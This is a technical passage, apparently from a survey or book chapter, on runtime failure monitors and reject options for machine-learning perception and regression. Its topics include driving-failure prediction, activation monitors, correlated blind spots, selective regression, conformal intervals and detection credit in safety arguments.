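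Even at 96% accuracy, an image can contain many errors because it has 1,274 patches. If the accuracy were the same for all labels, about 36 of the 892 remaining predictions in each image would be wrong. Averaging neighbouring patches removes some of these errors.

Collisions are too rare to learn from directly, so *Competence-Aware Path Planning via Introspective Perception* (2021) splits the prediction into two steps. It first estimates from the image which perception errors are likely, then estimates how likely those errors are to make navigation fail. The first step can be trained on small depth errors, which are common. *Introspective Perception for Mobile Robots* (2023) also argues for learning from small errors, since several together can cause a catastrophic failure. It reports that Monte Carlo dropout and an ensemble, without calibration, predicted almost no failures.

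### Driving errors and human takeovers

A monitor can also predict failures of the driving itself. Hecker, Dai and Van Gool (2018), in *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, trained a network to predict speed and steering angle from video, and counted a failure whenever its output differed too much from the human driver's. A second network predicts whether such a failure will occur within the next two seconds. They divided about 150,000 recorded sequences into three equal parts, one for training the driving network, one for training the monitor and one for testing. If both networks had learned from the same part, the monitor would have seen too few failures.

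Hecker and colleagues imagined a car that hands its most doubtful moments to a person, and compared it with one that hands over at regular intervals. They report the difference as a gain in safety. If the gain compares the failures that remain under the two rules, it corresponds to these detection rates:

| Deviation that counts as a failure | 10% manual driving | 25% manual driving | 40% manual driving |
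|---|---|---|---|
| 5° or 2 km/h | 16% | 37% | 56% |
| 7° or 3 km/h | 27% | 54% | 72% |
| 10° or 5 km/h | 41% | 70% | 87% |
| Regular intervals, any definition | 10% | 25% | 40% |

With the strictest definition, the monitor was only moderately better than regular handovers. Hecker and colleagues suggest noise in small steering movements may be one reason. A more fundamental problem with the labels is that the driving network isn't given the destination, so its output is often labeled a failure at intersections where the person turned and the network would have gone straight, even if both would have been safe.

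*Is it Safe to Drive?* (2018), a review of how to assess road scenes, criticizes this kind of score for depending heavily on the driving model and giving little insight into what makes a scene hazardous. The dependence matters little here, because a failure label is supposed to depend on the model. The lack of insight is a more serious problem for a person who has to take over, and Hecker and colleagues concede that the reason for an alarm is often hard to find.

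*Introspective Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving Using Late Fusion* (Kuhn, Hofbauer and colleagues, 2020) uses real disengagements, in which an automatic safety measure or a human ended self-driving. The monitor in the related *Introspective Black Box Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving* uses only the car's state data and the number of detected objects from up to ten seconds before each disengagement, while the 2020 monitor also uses camera images. According to IO+'s *New early warning system for self-driving cars warns of overly complex situations*, tests with BMW development vehicles on public roads produced about 2,500 interventions, and the monitor predicted failures up to seven seconds ahead with over 85% accuracy.

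The monitor's false-positive rate was 20%. If it judged consecutive ten-second sequences, it would raise about 72 false alarms in an hour of trouble-free driving. A car that needed one takeover an hour would get roughly one justified alarm for every 85 false ones. Takeovers are also imperfect labels, because a nervous driver may intervene without need, and a failure that nobody notices counts as a success.

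A vehicle at 50 km/h travels about 97 metres in seven seconds and about 28 metres in two. Both times are upper limits on the warning time, the interval between the alarm and the failure. Hecker and colleagues count their monitor's alarm as correct even if the failure has already begun when it sounds. How much warning a vehicle needs depends on its fallback.

### Monitors that use a detector's activations

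Other monitors take an object detector's internal activations as input. *Per Frame mAP Prediction for Continuous Performance Monitoring of Object Detection* (Rahman, 2021) describes a monitor that predicts when a detector's mean average precision on a frame, a summary of how well it finds objects of all classes, will fall below a critical threshold. *Introspection of 2D Object Detection Using Processed Neural Activation Patterns* (Yatbaz et al.) reports that raw activations can mislead such a monitor, and that processing them first reduced the share of missed errors by 14% on BDD, a large driving-image dataset.

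An average over a frame can hide a single missed pedestrian, so *LFA* (Keser and Knoll, 2026) labels a frame as an error if the detector misses any annotated object. Its monitor combines four of the detector's layers and learns how much weight to give each. The paper compares this monitor with earlier ones that use only the last layer, including the one in *Run-time Introspection of 2D Object Detection in Automated Driving Systems* (Yatbaz, Dianati and colleagues, 2024).

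It had the highest AUROC in all four tests, from 0.716 to 0.912. On BDD100K with the Faster R-CNN detector, it missed only 3% of the error frames. Keser and Knoll give no false-alarm rate, but an AUROC of 0.716 and a detection rate of 97% imply that it was at least 54% if the ROC curve is concave. Under the same assumption, more than half of the frames contained a missed object. The label treats a missed parked car in the distance the same as a missed child in the road. It is too broad to trigger a fallback, because a car can't hand over control in half of all frames.

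The monitor with the best AUROC also didn't always have the best operating point. With the DETR detector on KITTI, the new monitor missed 21% of error frames, while a simpler one that used only the last layer missed 6%.

*Run-Time Monitoring of 3D Object Detection in Automated Driving Systems* (Yatbaz et al., 2024) studies detectors that use lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. It finds that activations from earlier layers improve error detection but take more computation. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) reduces this computation by summarizing each activation channel with five statistics, such as the mean and maximum. A small network then processes the statistics from four frames, which cover 1.5 seconds.

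TRIM also has a narrower label. A frame is an error if the detector misses a road user within 50 metres ahead and 5.5 metres to either side. This left 918 error frames among the 6,019 in the test set, or 15%. Using four frames instead of one raised the AUROC from 0.686 to 0.704. Yatbaz and colleagues measured the variation between training runs but not between scenes, and the test has only 150 scenes of 20 seconds, so the gain is uncertain. The false alarms are a bigger problem:

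| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 24% | 27% |
| 80% | 50% | 22% |
| 90% | 64% | 20% |
| 95% | 76% | 18% |

The last column follows from the number of error frames. To catch 95% of them, the monitor has to flag 79% of all frames, and only 18% of the flagged frames contain an error, compared with 15% of all frames. The paper describes TRIM as a lightweight supervisory signal, not a standalone safety mechanism. The detector's own highest confidence score did even worse, with an AUROC of 0.436. Yatbaz and colleagues suggest this is because crowded frames contain more missed objects and also tend to have higher top scores.

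The three-layer version of TRIM had an AUROC of 0.692 for errors in the current frame, 0.687 for errors 1.5 seconds ahead and 0.668 for errors 2.5 seconds ahead. These scores may be close because some errors last several seconds. If the detector misses the same cyclist for three seconds, a monitor can predict the later misses by detecting the current one. Measuring how early TRIM warns of a miss would require testing only on frames before the miss begins, which Yatbaz and colleagues leave for future work.

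### Activation monitors that measure novelty

Some monitors use similar activations but no failure labels. *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (2018) describes a monitor that records which neurons near a network's output are on or off for each training example the network classifies correctly. The monitor raises an alarm when a new input's pattern differs from every recorded pattern by more than a set number of neurons. If the limit is one and the only recorded pattern is on-on-on-on, the monitor accepts on-off-on-on but raises an alarm for on-off-off-on, which differs by two neurons.

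A novelty monitor measures how much an input differs from the training examples that the network got right. A robot that has crossed a shiny floor a thousand times may still report an obstacle at every reflection. Rabiee and Biswas's monitor can learn that reflections cause errors, however familiar they are. A novelty monitor lacks this information, so it may not flag the error if the reflection produces the same pattern as a real obstacle that the network recognized correctly in training.

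In the TRIM experiments, a monitor trained on failure labels did better than a distance-based baseline, though neither did well. The baseline measured how far a frame's activation statistics were from those of the 50 nearest error-free training frames, and its AUROC was 0.617. The trained monitor used the same statistics from a single frame and reached 0.679.

A trained failure monitor can also respond to unfamiliar inputs, so the boundary isn't sharp. Daftry and colleagues' drone raised alarms over open ground, which it had never seen, as well as for overexposed images and fast rotations.

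### Shared blind spots

It is tempting to treat an external monitor network as an independent check. Daftry and colleagues claim that their monitor captures information orthogonal to the perception system's own beliefs. In their tests it ranked images better than the system's own uncertainty did, for three different depth methods. That is good evidence that the monitor adds information, but it doesn't establish that the two fail independently. Most of these monitors share a lot with the system they watch:

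| Monitor | Input in use | Shared with the monitored system |
|---|---|---|
| Daftry and colleagues | image and motion from the front camera | camera |
| Ramanagopal and colleagues | detections in neighbouring images | cameras and detector |
| Rabiee and Biswas | image from the left camera | camera |
| Hecker and colleagues | video, speed and steering angle | camera, network design and source of training data |
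| Yatbaz and colleagues (TRIM) | the detector's activations | lidar and the detector's early layers |

Suppose a detector misses 10% of pedestrians. A second network also looks for pedestrians and raises an alarm if it finds one that the detector missed. It misses 10% as well. If the misses were independent, both would miss 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of pedestrians, or 10 in 1,000. Now suppose that 100 of the 1,000 wear dark clothes at night and both networks find them hard to see:

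| Pedestrians | Number | Miss rate of each network | Missed by each | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to see | 900 | 2% | 18 | 0.4 |
| Dark clothes at night | 100 | 82% | 82 | 67.2 |
| **All** | **1,000** | **10%** | **100** | **67.6** |

Both networks miss the same 6.8% of pedestrians, nearly seven times the share that simple multiplication gives, so the alarm catches only 32% of the detector's misses instead of 90%. Within each row, the two networks' misses are independent. The whole effect comes from both networks having higher miss rates on the same pedestrians.

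If two networks each miss a share p of cases and their misses have a correlation of ρ, the share that both miss is

p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

In the example, the correlation ρ is 0.64. Even a correlation of 0.1 would nearly double the joint misses, from 1% to 1.9%. At a correlation of 1, the second network would catch none of the errors that the first one missed.

A different sensor can help without being more accurate. If the second network used a thermal camera and missed 10% of the pedestrians in each row, it would still miss 100 in total, but it would catch 90% of the detector's misses. The joint rate would be 1% again.

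A monitor can catch failures of an obstacle detector that uses the same camera, because the monitor's task is easier. For example, it only has to recognize glare, while the detector has to find obstacles behind the glare. This works if the cause of the failure is visible. If an unlit pedestrian leaves no trace in the image, the monitor can't distinguish the scene from an empty dark street, so it has to raise an alarm for both or for neither.

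Testers can find the 32% without guessing the correlation, by measuring how often the monitor catches the detector's actual misses. The labels for such a test also need to come from a source with different weaknesses. The Kinect that Rabiee and Biswas used works poorly in strong sunlight, so they could train outdoors only when there was little sunlight. Their results are therefore weak evidence of how the monitor would perform on a sunny day, when glare may be at its worst.

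## Refusing uncertain numerical predictions

Many models output a number instead of a label, such as the distance to an obstacle or a patient's expected medical costs. Statisticians call this regression, and selective regression lets the model refuse some inputs. Almost every numerical prediction is at least slightly wrong, so a tester has to decide how to judge errors. The tester can set a tolerance and count a prediction as wrong only if it is off by more than that, or average the size of the errors over the accepted predictions.

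### A distance estimator with a 0.5 m tolerance

Suppose a car uses one camera to estimate the distance to the vehicle ahead, partly from how tall the vehicle looks. A low trailer looks farther away than it is, so the estimates for low trailers are about 2 m too long. All other errors are random and follow bell curves:

| Scene | Estimates | Constant error | Standard deviation | Mean absolute error | Off by more than 0.5 m |
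|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear weather | 9,000 | none | 0.1 m | 0.08 m | 0 |
| Rain | 800 | none | 0.4 m | 0.32 m | 169 |
| Low trailers | 200 | 2 m too far | 0.1 m | 2.00 m | 200 |
| **All** | **10,000** | | | **0.14 m** | **369** |

The mean absolute error is 14 cm, well within the tolerance, but 3.7% of the estimates are off by more than 0.5 m. The average does not show that in 200 cases the car has about 2 m less room than its software estimates.

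The number of errors depends on the tolerance, and would be about 1,100 at 0.2 m and about 210 at 1 m. A developer should therefore base the tolerance on the application, for example on the spare distance that the braking software allows for. Once the tolerance is fixed, every estimate is either right or wrong, so the measures and guarantees for classifiers apply unchanged.

Errors of 0.6 m and 6 m count equally under a tolerance that both exceed, but the larger one has 100 times the squared error. Using one measure instead of the other can therefore change which estimates are refused. For example, an estimate in rain has a 21% chance of exceeding the tolerance and an expected squared error of 0.16 m². Another estimate is usually off by 0.1 m but has a 2% chance of being off by 4 m, which gives it an expected squared error of 0.33 m². The second estimate is worse by squared error, even though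 it is about a tenth as likely to exceed the tolerance.

### Refusing where the variance is highest

Let μ(x) be the average true value among inputs that look like x, and let σ²(x) be the variance of the true values around that average. If the model answers f(x), its expected squared error is

σ²(x) + (f(x) − μ(x))²

The best answer is μ(x), which makes the second term zero and leaves an expected squared error of σ²(x). If a refusal carries a penalty of λ, refusing gives a lower expected loss whenever σ²(x) is greater than λ. Chow's rule for two classes is a special case. If the classes are coded as 0 and 1, and class 1 has probability p, the variance is p(1 − p), which is highest when both classes are equally likely.

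Denis, Hebiri and Zaoui (2020), in *Regression with reject option and application to kNN*, proved this rule and turned it into a practical method. They point out that λ is hard to interpret and gives no control over how many inputs the system refuses. They therefore fix the share of refusals, ε, and refuse the inputs with the highest variance. Their plug-in method has three steps:

1. Fit a model to labelled data.
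2. Calculate the model's squared error on each labelled example, and fit a second model that predicts this squared error from the input. Its output is the estimated variance.
3. Run the second model on a separate set of unlabelled inputs, and set the threshold so that a share ε of them scores above it.

The third step needs no labels because the refusal rate depends only on the inputs.

Denis and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of aerofoil noise and on the toxicity of 546 chemicals to fish. With random forests, which average many decision trees, refusing half of the aerofoil inputs halved the error. With support vector machines on the toxicity data, the error did not fall steadily as the system refused more inputs. They suspected that the variance estimate was poor. When they kept the same predictions but estimated the variance with a random forest, the error fell steadily,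 which supports their explanation.

### When the model is biased

The variance rule assumes that the model gives the best possible answer. The distance estimator violates this assumption because it consistently overestimates the distance to low trailers by 2 m. The variance for these trailers is only 0.01 m², the same as in clear weather, but the expected squared error is 0.01 + 2² = 4.01 m².

Suppose the system refuses 8% of its estimates:

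| Refuse the estimates with the highest | What the system refuses | Errors caught, of 369 | Mean squared error of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | all 800 in rain | 169 | 0.097 m² |
| Expected squared error | all 200 trailers and 600 in rain | 327 | 0.013 m² |

Without refusals, the mean squared error is 0.102 m², so refusing by variance hardly improves it. *DEUP* (Lahlou, Jain and colleagues, 2021) uses the same formula to argue that variance misses errors caused by a badly chosen model.

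The plug-in method can partly correct for this. For a fixed model, the squared errors on new data average to the whole sum, including the bias, so a second model fitted to them could learn to flag low trailers. Denis and colleagues instead use the squared errors on the data used to fit the first model. Those errors may be misleadingly small, as with failure predictors trained on a classifier's own training images.

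*Pointwise Tracking the Optimal Regression Function*, an earlier paper on regression with a reject option, also uses a tolerance, but measures it from the prediction of the best model of a given type instead of from the true value. If that model places low trailers 2 m too far away, an estimate can be within the tolerance and still be 2 m off.

### Three ways to predict the size of an error

A classifier's softmax outputs provide a ready-made confidence score. An ordinary regression network outputs only its prediction, so the developer has to add something that estimates the error.

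A common choice is a second output for the variance. The network then describes a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and training minimizes the average of

ln σ + (y − μ)² / (2σ²)

For an error of 1 m, this loss is about 47.7 if σ is 0.1 m and 0.5 if σ is 1 m, so predicting a small σ for a large error is heavily penalized. For a group of similar inputs, the σ² that minimizes the loss is their mean squared error on the training data, which includes any bias but may again be too small. *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?* (Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön, 2023) notes that such a variance captures noise in the data but not uncertainty about the network's parameters. An ensemble adds the spread between several networks' predictions, but this doesn't help with low trailers if every network makes the same 2 m error.

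Another approach adds an output that predicts the network's loss on each example. *Learning Loss for Active Learning* (2019) describes a small module that takes features from several layers of the main network and is trained with it. Because the module predicts whatever loss the main network uses, the same design works whether the network predicts labels or distances. It was designed to choose which unlabelled examples people should label next. As a reject option, it has the same weakness as ConfidNet, because it learns from losses on training data.

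DEUP trains a separate error model to predict the loss on examples that the main model has not yet learned from. Lahlou and colleagues illustrate this with a Gaussian process, which fits a curve and gives an uncertainty band around it. They fitted one to points from two separate ranges, and between those ranges the true curve lay far outside the band. When they added five points and refitted the Gaussian process, the band shrank to almost nothing everywhere. DEUP gave more reasonable uncertainty estimates because it had learned from the first model's errors on the new points that the original band was too narrow.

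DEUP then subtracts an estimate of the noise, leaving the part of the error that more data or a better model could remove. This remainder is useful for deciding where to collect data, but a reject option should use the predicted error without the subtraction. In the distance example, the remainder is zero in both rain and clear weather, although one in five estimates in rain is off by more than the tolerance. The full predicted error ranks the scenes correctly, at 4.01 m² for low trailers, 0.16 m² in rain and 0.01 m² in clear weather. A separate error model is therefore the best of these options for finding a consistent bias, if its training data include enough low trailers.

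### Sparsification curves

A sparsification curve measures how well an uncertainty estimate ranks errors by size. The tester removes predictions step by step, starting with the most uncertain, and plots the average error of those that remain. For a second curve, called the oracle, the tester removes the predictions with the largest actual errors first. The area between the two curves is the area under the sparsification error curve (AUSE), and lower is better. AUSE plays the same role for numerical predictions as excess AURC does for classifiers.

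For the distance estimator, the mean absolute error of the remaining estimates is:

| Share removed | Removed by variance | Removed by true expected error | Removed by actual error (oracle) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 13.7 cm | 13.7 cm | 13.7 cm |
| 2% | 13.4 cm | 9.9 cm | 9.9 cm |
| 8% | 12.2 cm | 8.5 cm | 7.8 cm |

Even a perfect estimate of the expected error falls short of the oracle at 8%, because nobody can predict which estimates in rain will have large errors. An AUSE of zero is therefore usually impossible.

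*Uncertainty Estimates and Multi-Hypotheses Networks for Optical Flow* (2018) used AUSE to compare methods that estimate how far each pixel moves between two video frames. On the clean version of Sintel, an animated film, the older method ProbFlow had a lower average error than the strongest new network (1.87 pixels, compared with 2.19) but was much worse at ranking its own errors (an AUSE of 0.162, compared with 0.089).

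The oracle used in AUSE depends on the model's errors, so the curves are directly comparable only when the uncertainty measures rate the same predictions, as *PDC-Net+* (2021) notes. Averaging also affects what AUSE measures. *A Benchmark and a Baseline for Robust Multi-view Depth Estimation* (2022) calculates a curve for each test sample and then averages the curves. This tests how well an uncertainty measure ranks pixels within a sample, so a measure isn't penalized if it can't distinguish a good depth map from a bad one.

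Two curves can cross, as risk-coverage curves can. In *U²Flow* (2026), the older PDC-Net+ did slightly better on KITTI street images when few pixels were removed, but U²Flow stayed closer to the oracle over a wider range.

AUSE does not depend on the scale of the uncertainty. Gustafsson and colleagues point out that a model can get a perfect sparsification result even if every uncertainty it reports is too small. A car that bases its safety margin on those uncertainties would leave too little room.

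### Conformal intervals and their width

Conformal prediction attaches an interval to each prediction, with a guarantee on how often the intervals contain the true value. In its simplest form, the developer measures the absolute errors on a calibration set, finds the value that 90% of them don't exceed, and extends the interval by that amount above and below each new prediction. With a small correction for the size of the calibration set, the intervals contain the true value at least 90% of the time on average. The guarantee assumes that the calibration data and new inputs are exchangeable.

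For the distance estimator, this gives intervals of about ±0.21 m. They contain the true distance in 90% of all cases, but in only about 40% of cases in rain and in none of the cases with low trailers. The intervals have the same width for every input, so the width doesn't indicate which estimates to refuse.

Sokol, Moniz and Chawla (2024), in *Conformalized Selective Regression*, use intervals whose width varies. They train a model to predict a lower bound l(x) and an upper bound u(x), and use the calibration set to find a correction q. The final width is

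W(x) = u(x) − l(x) + 2q

The system refuses an input if W(x) reaches a threshold. Sokol and colleagues say that the conformal step makes the uncertainty account for the model's biases. However, q is the same for every input, so it cannot change how the inputs are ranked, and at a fixed coverage the system would refuse the same inputs without the conformal step. Any advantage in ranking must come from the model that predicts the bounds. The correction matters if the developer sets the threshold in metres, because it brings the widths closer to the right scale.

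The main tests used four datasets, three types of model and coverages from 80% to 95%. The method had the lowest error in 37 of 48 comparisons with two other rejection rules. With XGBoost, a form of gradient boosting, another rule had lower error at every coverage on two of the datasets. The method also did best on 20 of 25 further datasets.

Those 25 results depend on how Sokol and colleagues choose the best trade-off. They divide each squared error by the largest one among the compared methods, then pick the point closest to zero error and full coverage. Suppose one rule has a squared error of 4 at 80% coverage and another has a squared error of 1 at 50%. If the largest squared error is 10, their distances from the ideal point are 0.45 and 0.51, so the first rule ranks higher. If the largest is 5, the distances are 0.82 and 0.54, and the second ranks higher. Adding or removing a poor method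 can therefore change which rule ranks best.

### When refusing more raises the error

Refusing more inputs can make a classifier less accurate for some groups, and Shah, Bu and colleagues found the same for numerical predictions in *Selective Regression Under Fairness Criteria* (2021). They predicted annual medical costs for 662 women and 338 men. When one network trained by likelihood predicted both the cost and its variance, refusing more predictions lowered the error for women but raised it for men. When a separate network trained on squared errors predicted the variance, refusing more raised the error for both groups, so answering everything was better.

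They use an artificial example to explain how this happens. A majority group makes up 90% of the data, and its noise has a variance of 0.1X₁ + 0.15X₂, where both inputs lie between 0 and 1. For the minority, the variance is 0.1X₁ + 0.15(1 − X₂), so it falls as X₂ rises. A model that doesn't use group membership learns the weighted average, 0.015 + 0.1X₁ + 0.12X₂. This predicted variance is lowest when both inputs are zero, so the system treats those cases as the safest. But the minority's variance there is 0.15, above its own average of 0.125.

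Shah and colleagues call a system fair if every group's error falls, or at least doesn't rise, when coverage falls. They prove that this holds if the network's internal features predict the mean and variance equally well for every group, and they add training penalties to encourage that condition. On data about crime in US communities, one version reduced the minority group's error, averaged over coverages, from 0.0345 to 0.0296, while the overall error rose from 0.0075 to 0.0079. The medical cost results are less certain because the test set, a fifth of the data, includes only about 68 men. The method needs group labels only during training.

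### Intervals under changed conditions

Gustafsson and colleagues tested whether 90% intervals still contain the true value 90% of the time when the images change. They calibrated all the intervals on held-out images from the original conditions. When the test images came from the same source, the intervals from five common methods all contained the true value close to 90% of the time.

The results were much worse when the test images differed from the training images. In one test, networks trained on images with 50 to 150 cells had to count the cells in images with 1 to 200. The intervals from an ensemble of five networks with variance outputs contained the true count in only about 59% of cases. If the test counts were evenly spread and the intervals still contained the true count for 90% of images with 50 to 150 cells, they did so for only about 27% of the other images. On heart scans,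 where the test images showed larger volumes than the training images, the five methods' intervals contained the true value in 60% to 80% of cases. No method reached 90% on any of the six real-world datasets. The conformal methods also failed, because the changes violated the assumption behind their guarantee.

Gustafsson and colleagues also let some systems refuse images, using either the predicted variance or a novelty score. They set each threshold to accept 95% of the held-out images. The novelty scores did relatively well, but in many cases the intervals on accepted images still contained the true value too rarely.

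### Narrow intervals that miss

Refusing inputs can also break an interval's guarantee even when conditions stay the same. Suppose 100 of 1,000 intervals miss the true value, as a 90% guarantee allows. If the system keeps the 500 narrowest intervals and all 100 misses are among them, 20% of the accepted intervals are wrong. *Selective conformal inference with false coverage-statement rate control* (2023) corrects the calibration for this selection. In simulations, the method controlled the share of misses accurately and gave narrower intervals than an alternative correction. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) describes research combining conformal methods with refusal as small but growing. Bai and Jin's limit on the average loss per accepted answer, described earlier, could also be used here by assigning a loss of 1 to every distance error above 0.5 m.

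Rubi and Katz (2026), in *Selective Prediction Intervals*, found that intervals that miss the true value tend to be narrow. On 18 datasets, interval width separated misses from hits with a median AUROC of 0.38, which is worse than chance. Width was better at identifying large prediction errors, with an AUROC of 0.72, but that test left out the inputs whose intervals had missed. The error can't exceed the width if both the prediction and the true value lie inside the interval, but the width sets no limit when the interval misses. For example, the low trailers have large errors that vary little, so a model can give them narrow intervals that are all in the wrong place.

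SelPI trains two extra outputs, called gates, together with the prediction and its interval. One gate estimates how likely the interval is to miss the true value, and the other estimates how likely the prediction is to be far from it. The system answers only if both gates accept. The first gate had an AUROC of 0.79 for detecting misses. When the system answered about 70% of inputs, its median miss rate was 5.4%, compared with 11.3% for refusing the widest of the same intervals.

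This comparison may favour the gates, because training gives less weight to inputs that the gates are likely to refuse, which may make the interval widths less informative than in a model trained without gates. Rubi and Katz also compared a single-gate version with the disagreement among five separately trained networks, and the gate made better use of its model's errors on every dataset. Refusing inputs by disagreement usually reduced the prediction error less than refusing them by interval width.

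The gates helped most when the noise varied strongly from input to input and added little when it was nearly constant, as in estimating people's ages from photographs. On that task, SelPI was off by 7.59 years on average when it made predictions for 70–80% of the photographs, compared with 6.29 years for SelectiveNet, which gives no intervals. SelPI does not guarantee how often its accepted intervals contain the true value. A developer who needs such a guarantee would have to recalibrate the intervals for the inputs that the gates accept.

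## When a reject option counts as a detection control

An analyst who wants to credit a reject option as a detection control needs an argument with five premises:

1. At the threshold in use, the reject option catches a stated share of the errors that matter, with a confidence bound on that share.
2. It also does so in the conditions of use.
3. It does not fail for the same reasons as the model.
4. The alarm comes in time.
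5. The fallback is safe, and bearable at the resulting false-alarm rate.

*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) cites UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, under which a valid safety argument must support every claim with evidence and base that evidence on objective data. A high detection rate is therefore not enough if the fallback is untested.

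### A risk guarantee with no detection

Developers often support a reject option with a certified limit on selective risk. Suppose a classifier gets 0.5% of its inputs wrong and has to keep its selective risk below 1%. A threshold that accepts everything meets this limit. If the classifier makes 50 errors on 10,000 test inputs, its true error rate is below about 0.63% with 95% confidence, so the 1% limit can be certified. But the system rejects nothing, so its detection rate is zero.

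The reject option in the earlier 10,000-input example caught 150 of 200 errors. Both systems pass on the same number of errors:

| | Errors made | Errors caught | Errors passed on | Correct answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Accurate classifier, nothing rejected** | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| **Less accurate classifier with a reject option** | 200 | 150 | 50 | 850 |

One reply is that a low accepted risk is all that safety needs. I think this is mostly right.

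A silent failure does the same harm whichever system it comes from, and the accurate classifier is the better product because it answers every input. An analyst should give it a good occurrence rating, since its failures are rare, but no credit for detection.

Mixing up the two kinds of credit leads to double counting. The share of inputs that end as silent failures is the error rate times the share of errors missed, which is 0.5% × 100% = 0.5% for the accurate classifier and 2% × 25% = 0.5% for the other. If an analyst enters the second classifier's 0.5% rate of accepted errors as the occurrence and also claims 75% detection, the estimate drops to 0.125%, a quarter of the true rate.

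The two systems can also differ in how many errors they pass on when a fault develops later. If a dirty lens adds 100 errors per 10,000 inputs, the system that rejects nothing passes on all 100, while the other passes on 25, provided its reject option catches the new errors as often as the old ones.

### Which errors the reject option catches

If a reject option catches 150 of 200 errors, the developer can claim with 95% confidence that its true detection rate is at least about 69%, but not that it is 75%. This assumes that the errors are independent and that the developer fixed the threshold beforehand.

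This figure treats all errors as equally bad. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, point out that reading a 30 speed limit as 20 is less severe than reading a stop sign as a 30 limit. Suppose 20 of the 200 errors are severe, and each counts as much as ten minor ones. The credit then depends on which 150 errors the system caught:

| Minor errors caught, of 180 | Severe errors caught, of 20 | Plain detection rate | Weighted detection rate | Lower 95% bound for severe errors |
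|---|---|---|---|---|
| 144 | 6 | 75% | 54% | 14% |
| 132 | 18 | 75% | 82% | 72% |

If a severe error counts as 100 minor ones, the weighted rate in the first row falls to 34%.

Weighting is useful for comparing monitors, but it fits awkwardly into failure mode and effects analysis, where severity already has its own rating. It is cleaner to list "stop sign read as a speed limit" as a separate failure mode, so that its detection rating depends on 20 errors instead of 200. In the first row, the control would get almost no credit for this failure. To support a detection rate of 90%, the developer would need a sample of 29 severe errors and the control would have to catch them all. Collecting that many would take about 14,500 labelled inputs on average.

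### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Guerin and colleagues propose three measures for any monitor that can raise an alarm about a model. They score what happens after each prediction in two ways, by how safe the system stays and by how much of its mission it completes. The measures are differences between average scores:

- Safety gain is the safety score with the monitor minus the score without it.
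- Residual hazard is the safety score with a perfect model minus the score with the monitored one.
- Availability cost is the mission score without the monitor minus the score with it.

In the simplest version, each accepted error reduces safety by one unit, and each withheld correct answer reduces mission value by one unit. The running example then has a safety gain of 0.015, a residual hazard of 0.005 and an availability cost of 0.085. Residual hazard here equals the generalized risk that Traub and colleagues use, and the detection rate is the safety gain divided by the error rate.

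The measures are more informative when the scores reflect real consequences. Guerin and colleagues simulated a car that brakes when it detects a pedestrian stepping out between parked cars. Their monitor stopped the car if the image lost contrast or detection boxes appeared too suddenly. They ran the scene 53 times with disturbances such as smoke, sun flare and noise.

On individual images, the monitor performed much like the running example, flagging about 76% of those with detection errors and about 9% of those without. It did much worse at preventing accidents. Without the monitor, eight runs (15%) ended in a collision, and the monitor prevented only about half of these. It also cut driving time by 80%, because one alarm stopped the car for the rest of the run. Eight collisions are too few for a precise estimate of how many the monitor prevents, but the loss of driving time is too large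 to ignore.

*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), a survey, also favours replaying the same scenarios with and without a monitor. This requires a simulator, so many researchers apply the three measures to labelled images instead.

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, did this for a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. It was wrong on 20% of 2,212 synthetic test images. One monitor checked the aircraft's position and attitude, another checked image properties such as brightness, and a third compared the network's raw outputs with those of correct detections. Dividing their safety gains and availability costs by the shares of wrong and correct images gives these rates:

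| Monitor | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Position and attitude | 23% | 20% |
| Image properties | 20% | 19% |
| Network outputs | 20% | 8% |
| All three | 48% | 39% |

The first two monitors are meant to detect unsuitable conditions, but they were barely better at finding errors than refusing images at random. Three monitors that refused images at random would also catch more errors together than alone, so the larger combined gain is weak evidence for Dario and colleagues' conclusion that the monitors complement each other. They acknowledge that the loss of availability is too high for safety-critical use.

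### Evidence for the conditions of use

Dario and colleagues also corrupted the test images. With the strongest noise, the network was wrong on 82% of them. The monitor based on the network's outputs caught only 6% of these errors while refusing 46% of the correct results, which is worse than refusing images at random. One likely reason is that it examines only the boxes the network outputs, so it has nothing to examine when the network finds no runway. The monitor for image properties caught every error, but only because it refused every image.

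A detection rate from ordinary images therefore says little about noisy ones. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, make a similar objection to estimating a single failure rate for a component. They divide the conditions of use into situations, such as rain or no rain, high or low wind, and day or night, and keep a separate record for each combination. Each record includes an explicit uncertainty,

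u = W / (n + W)

where n is the number of observations and W is usually the number of possible outcomes. With two outcomes, u is 1 before any observations and 0.02 after 98. If the system isn't sure which situation it was in, it divides an observation among the possible situations according to their probabilities.

The same bookkeeping would work for a reject option, with each error recorded as caught or missed. It would quickly show how little evidence there is. For example, three conditions with two values each make eight situations, so 200 errors would average 25 per situation. Even if the reject option caught all 25 errors in one situation, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that its detection rate there is at least 89%.

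Kläs and Sembach (2019), in *Uncertainty Wrappers for Data-Driven Models*, include the conditions in the confidence score. An uncertainty wrapper treats the model as a black box and estimates the chance that its answer is wrong, based on how well the model fits its task, the quality of the input, and whether the input lies within the model's intended scope. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (2022) explains that a "dependable" estimate in this framework is an upper bound that holds at a stated confidence level.

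Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023), in *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, built an uncertainty wrapper for German traffic signs. They added rain, haze, darkness, dirt and other defects to the images. They then used a decision tree to group the images by these defects, and calculated an upper bound on each group's error rate at 99.9% confidence. The extended version also takes a majority vote over the model's answers for up to ten successive images of a sign, and uses features such as how many of the earlier answers agree with the vote.

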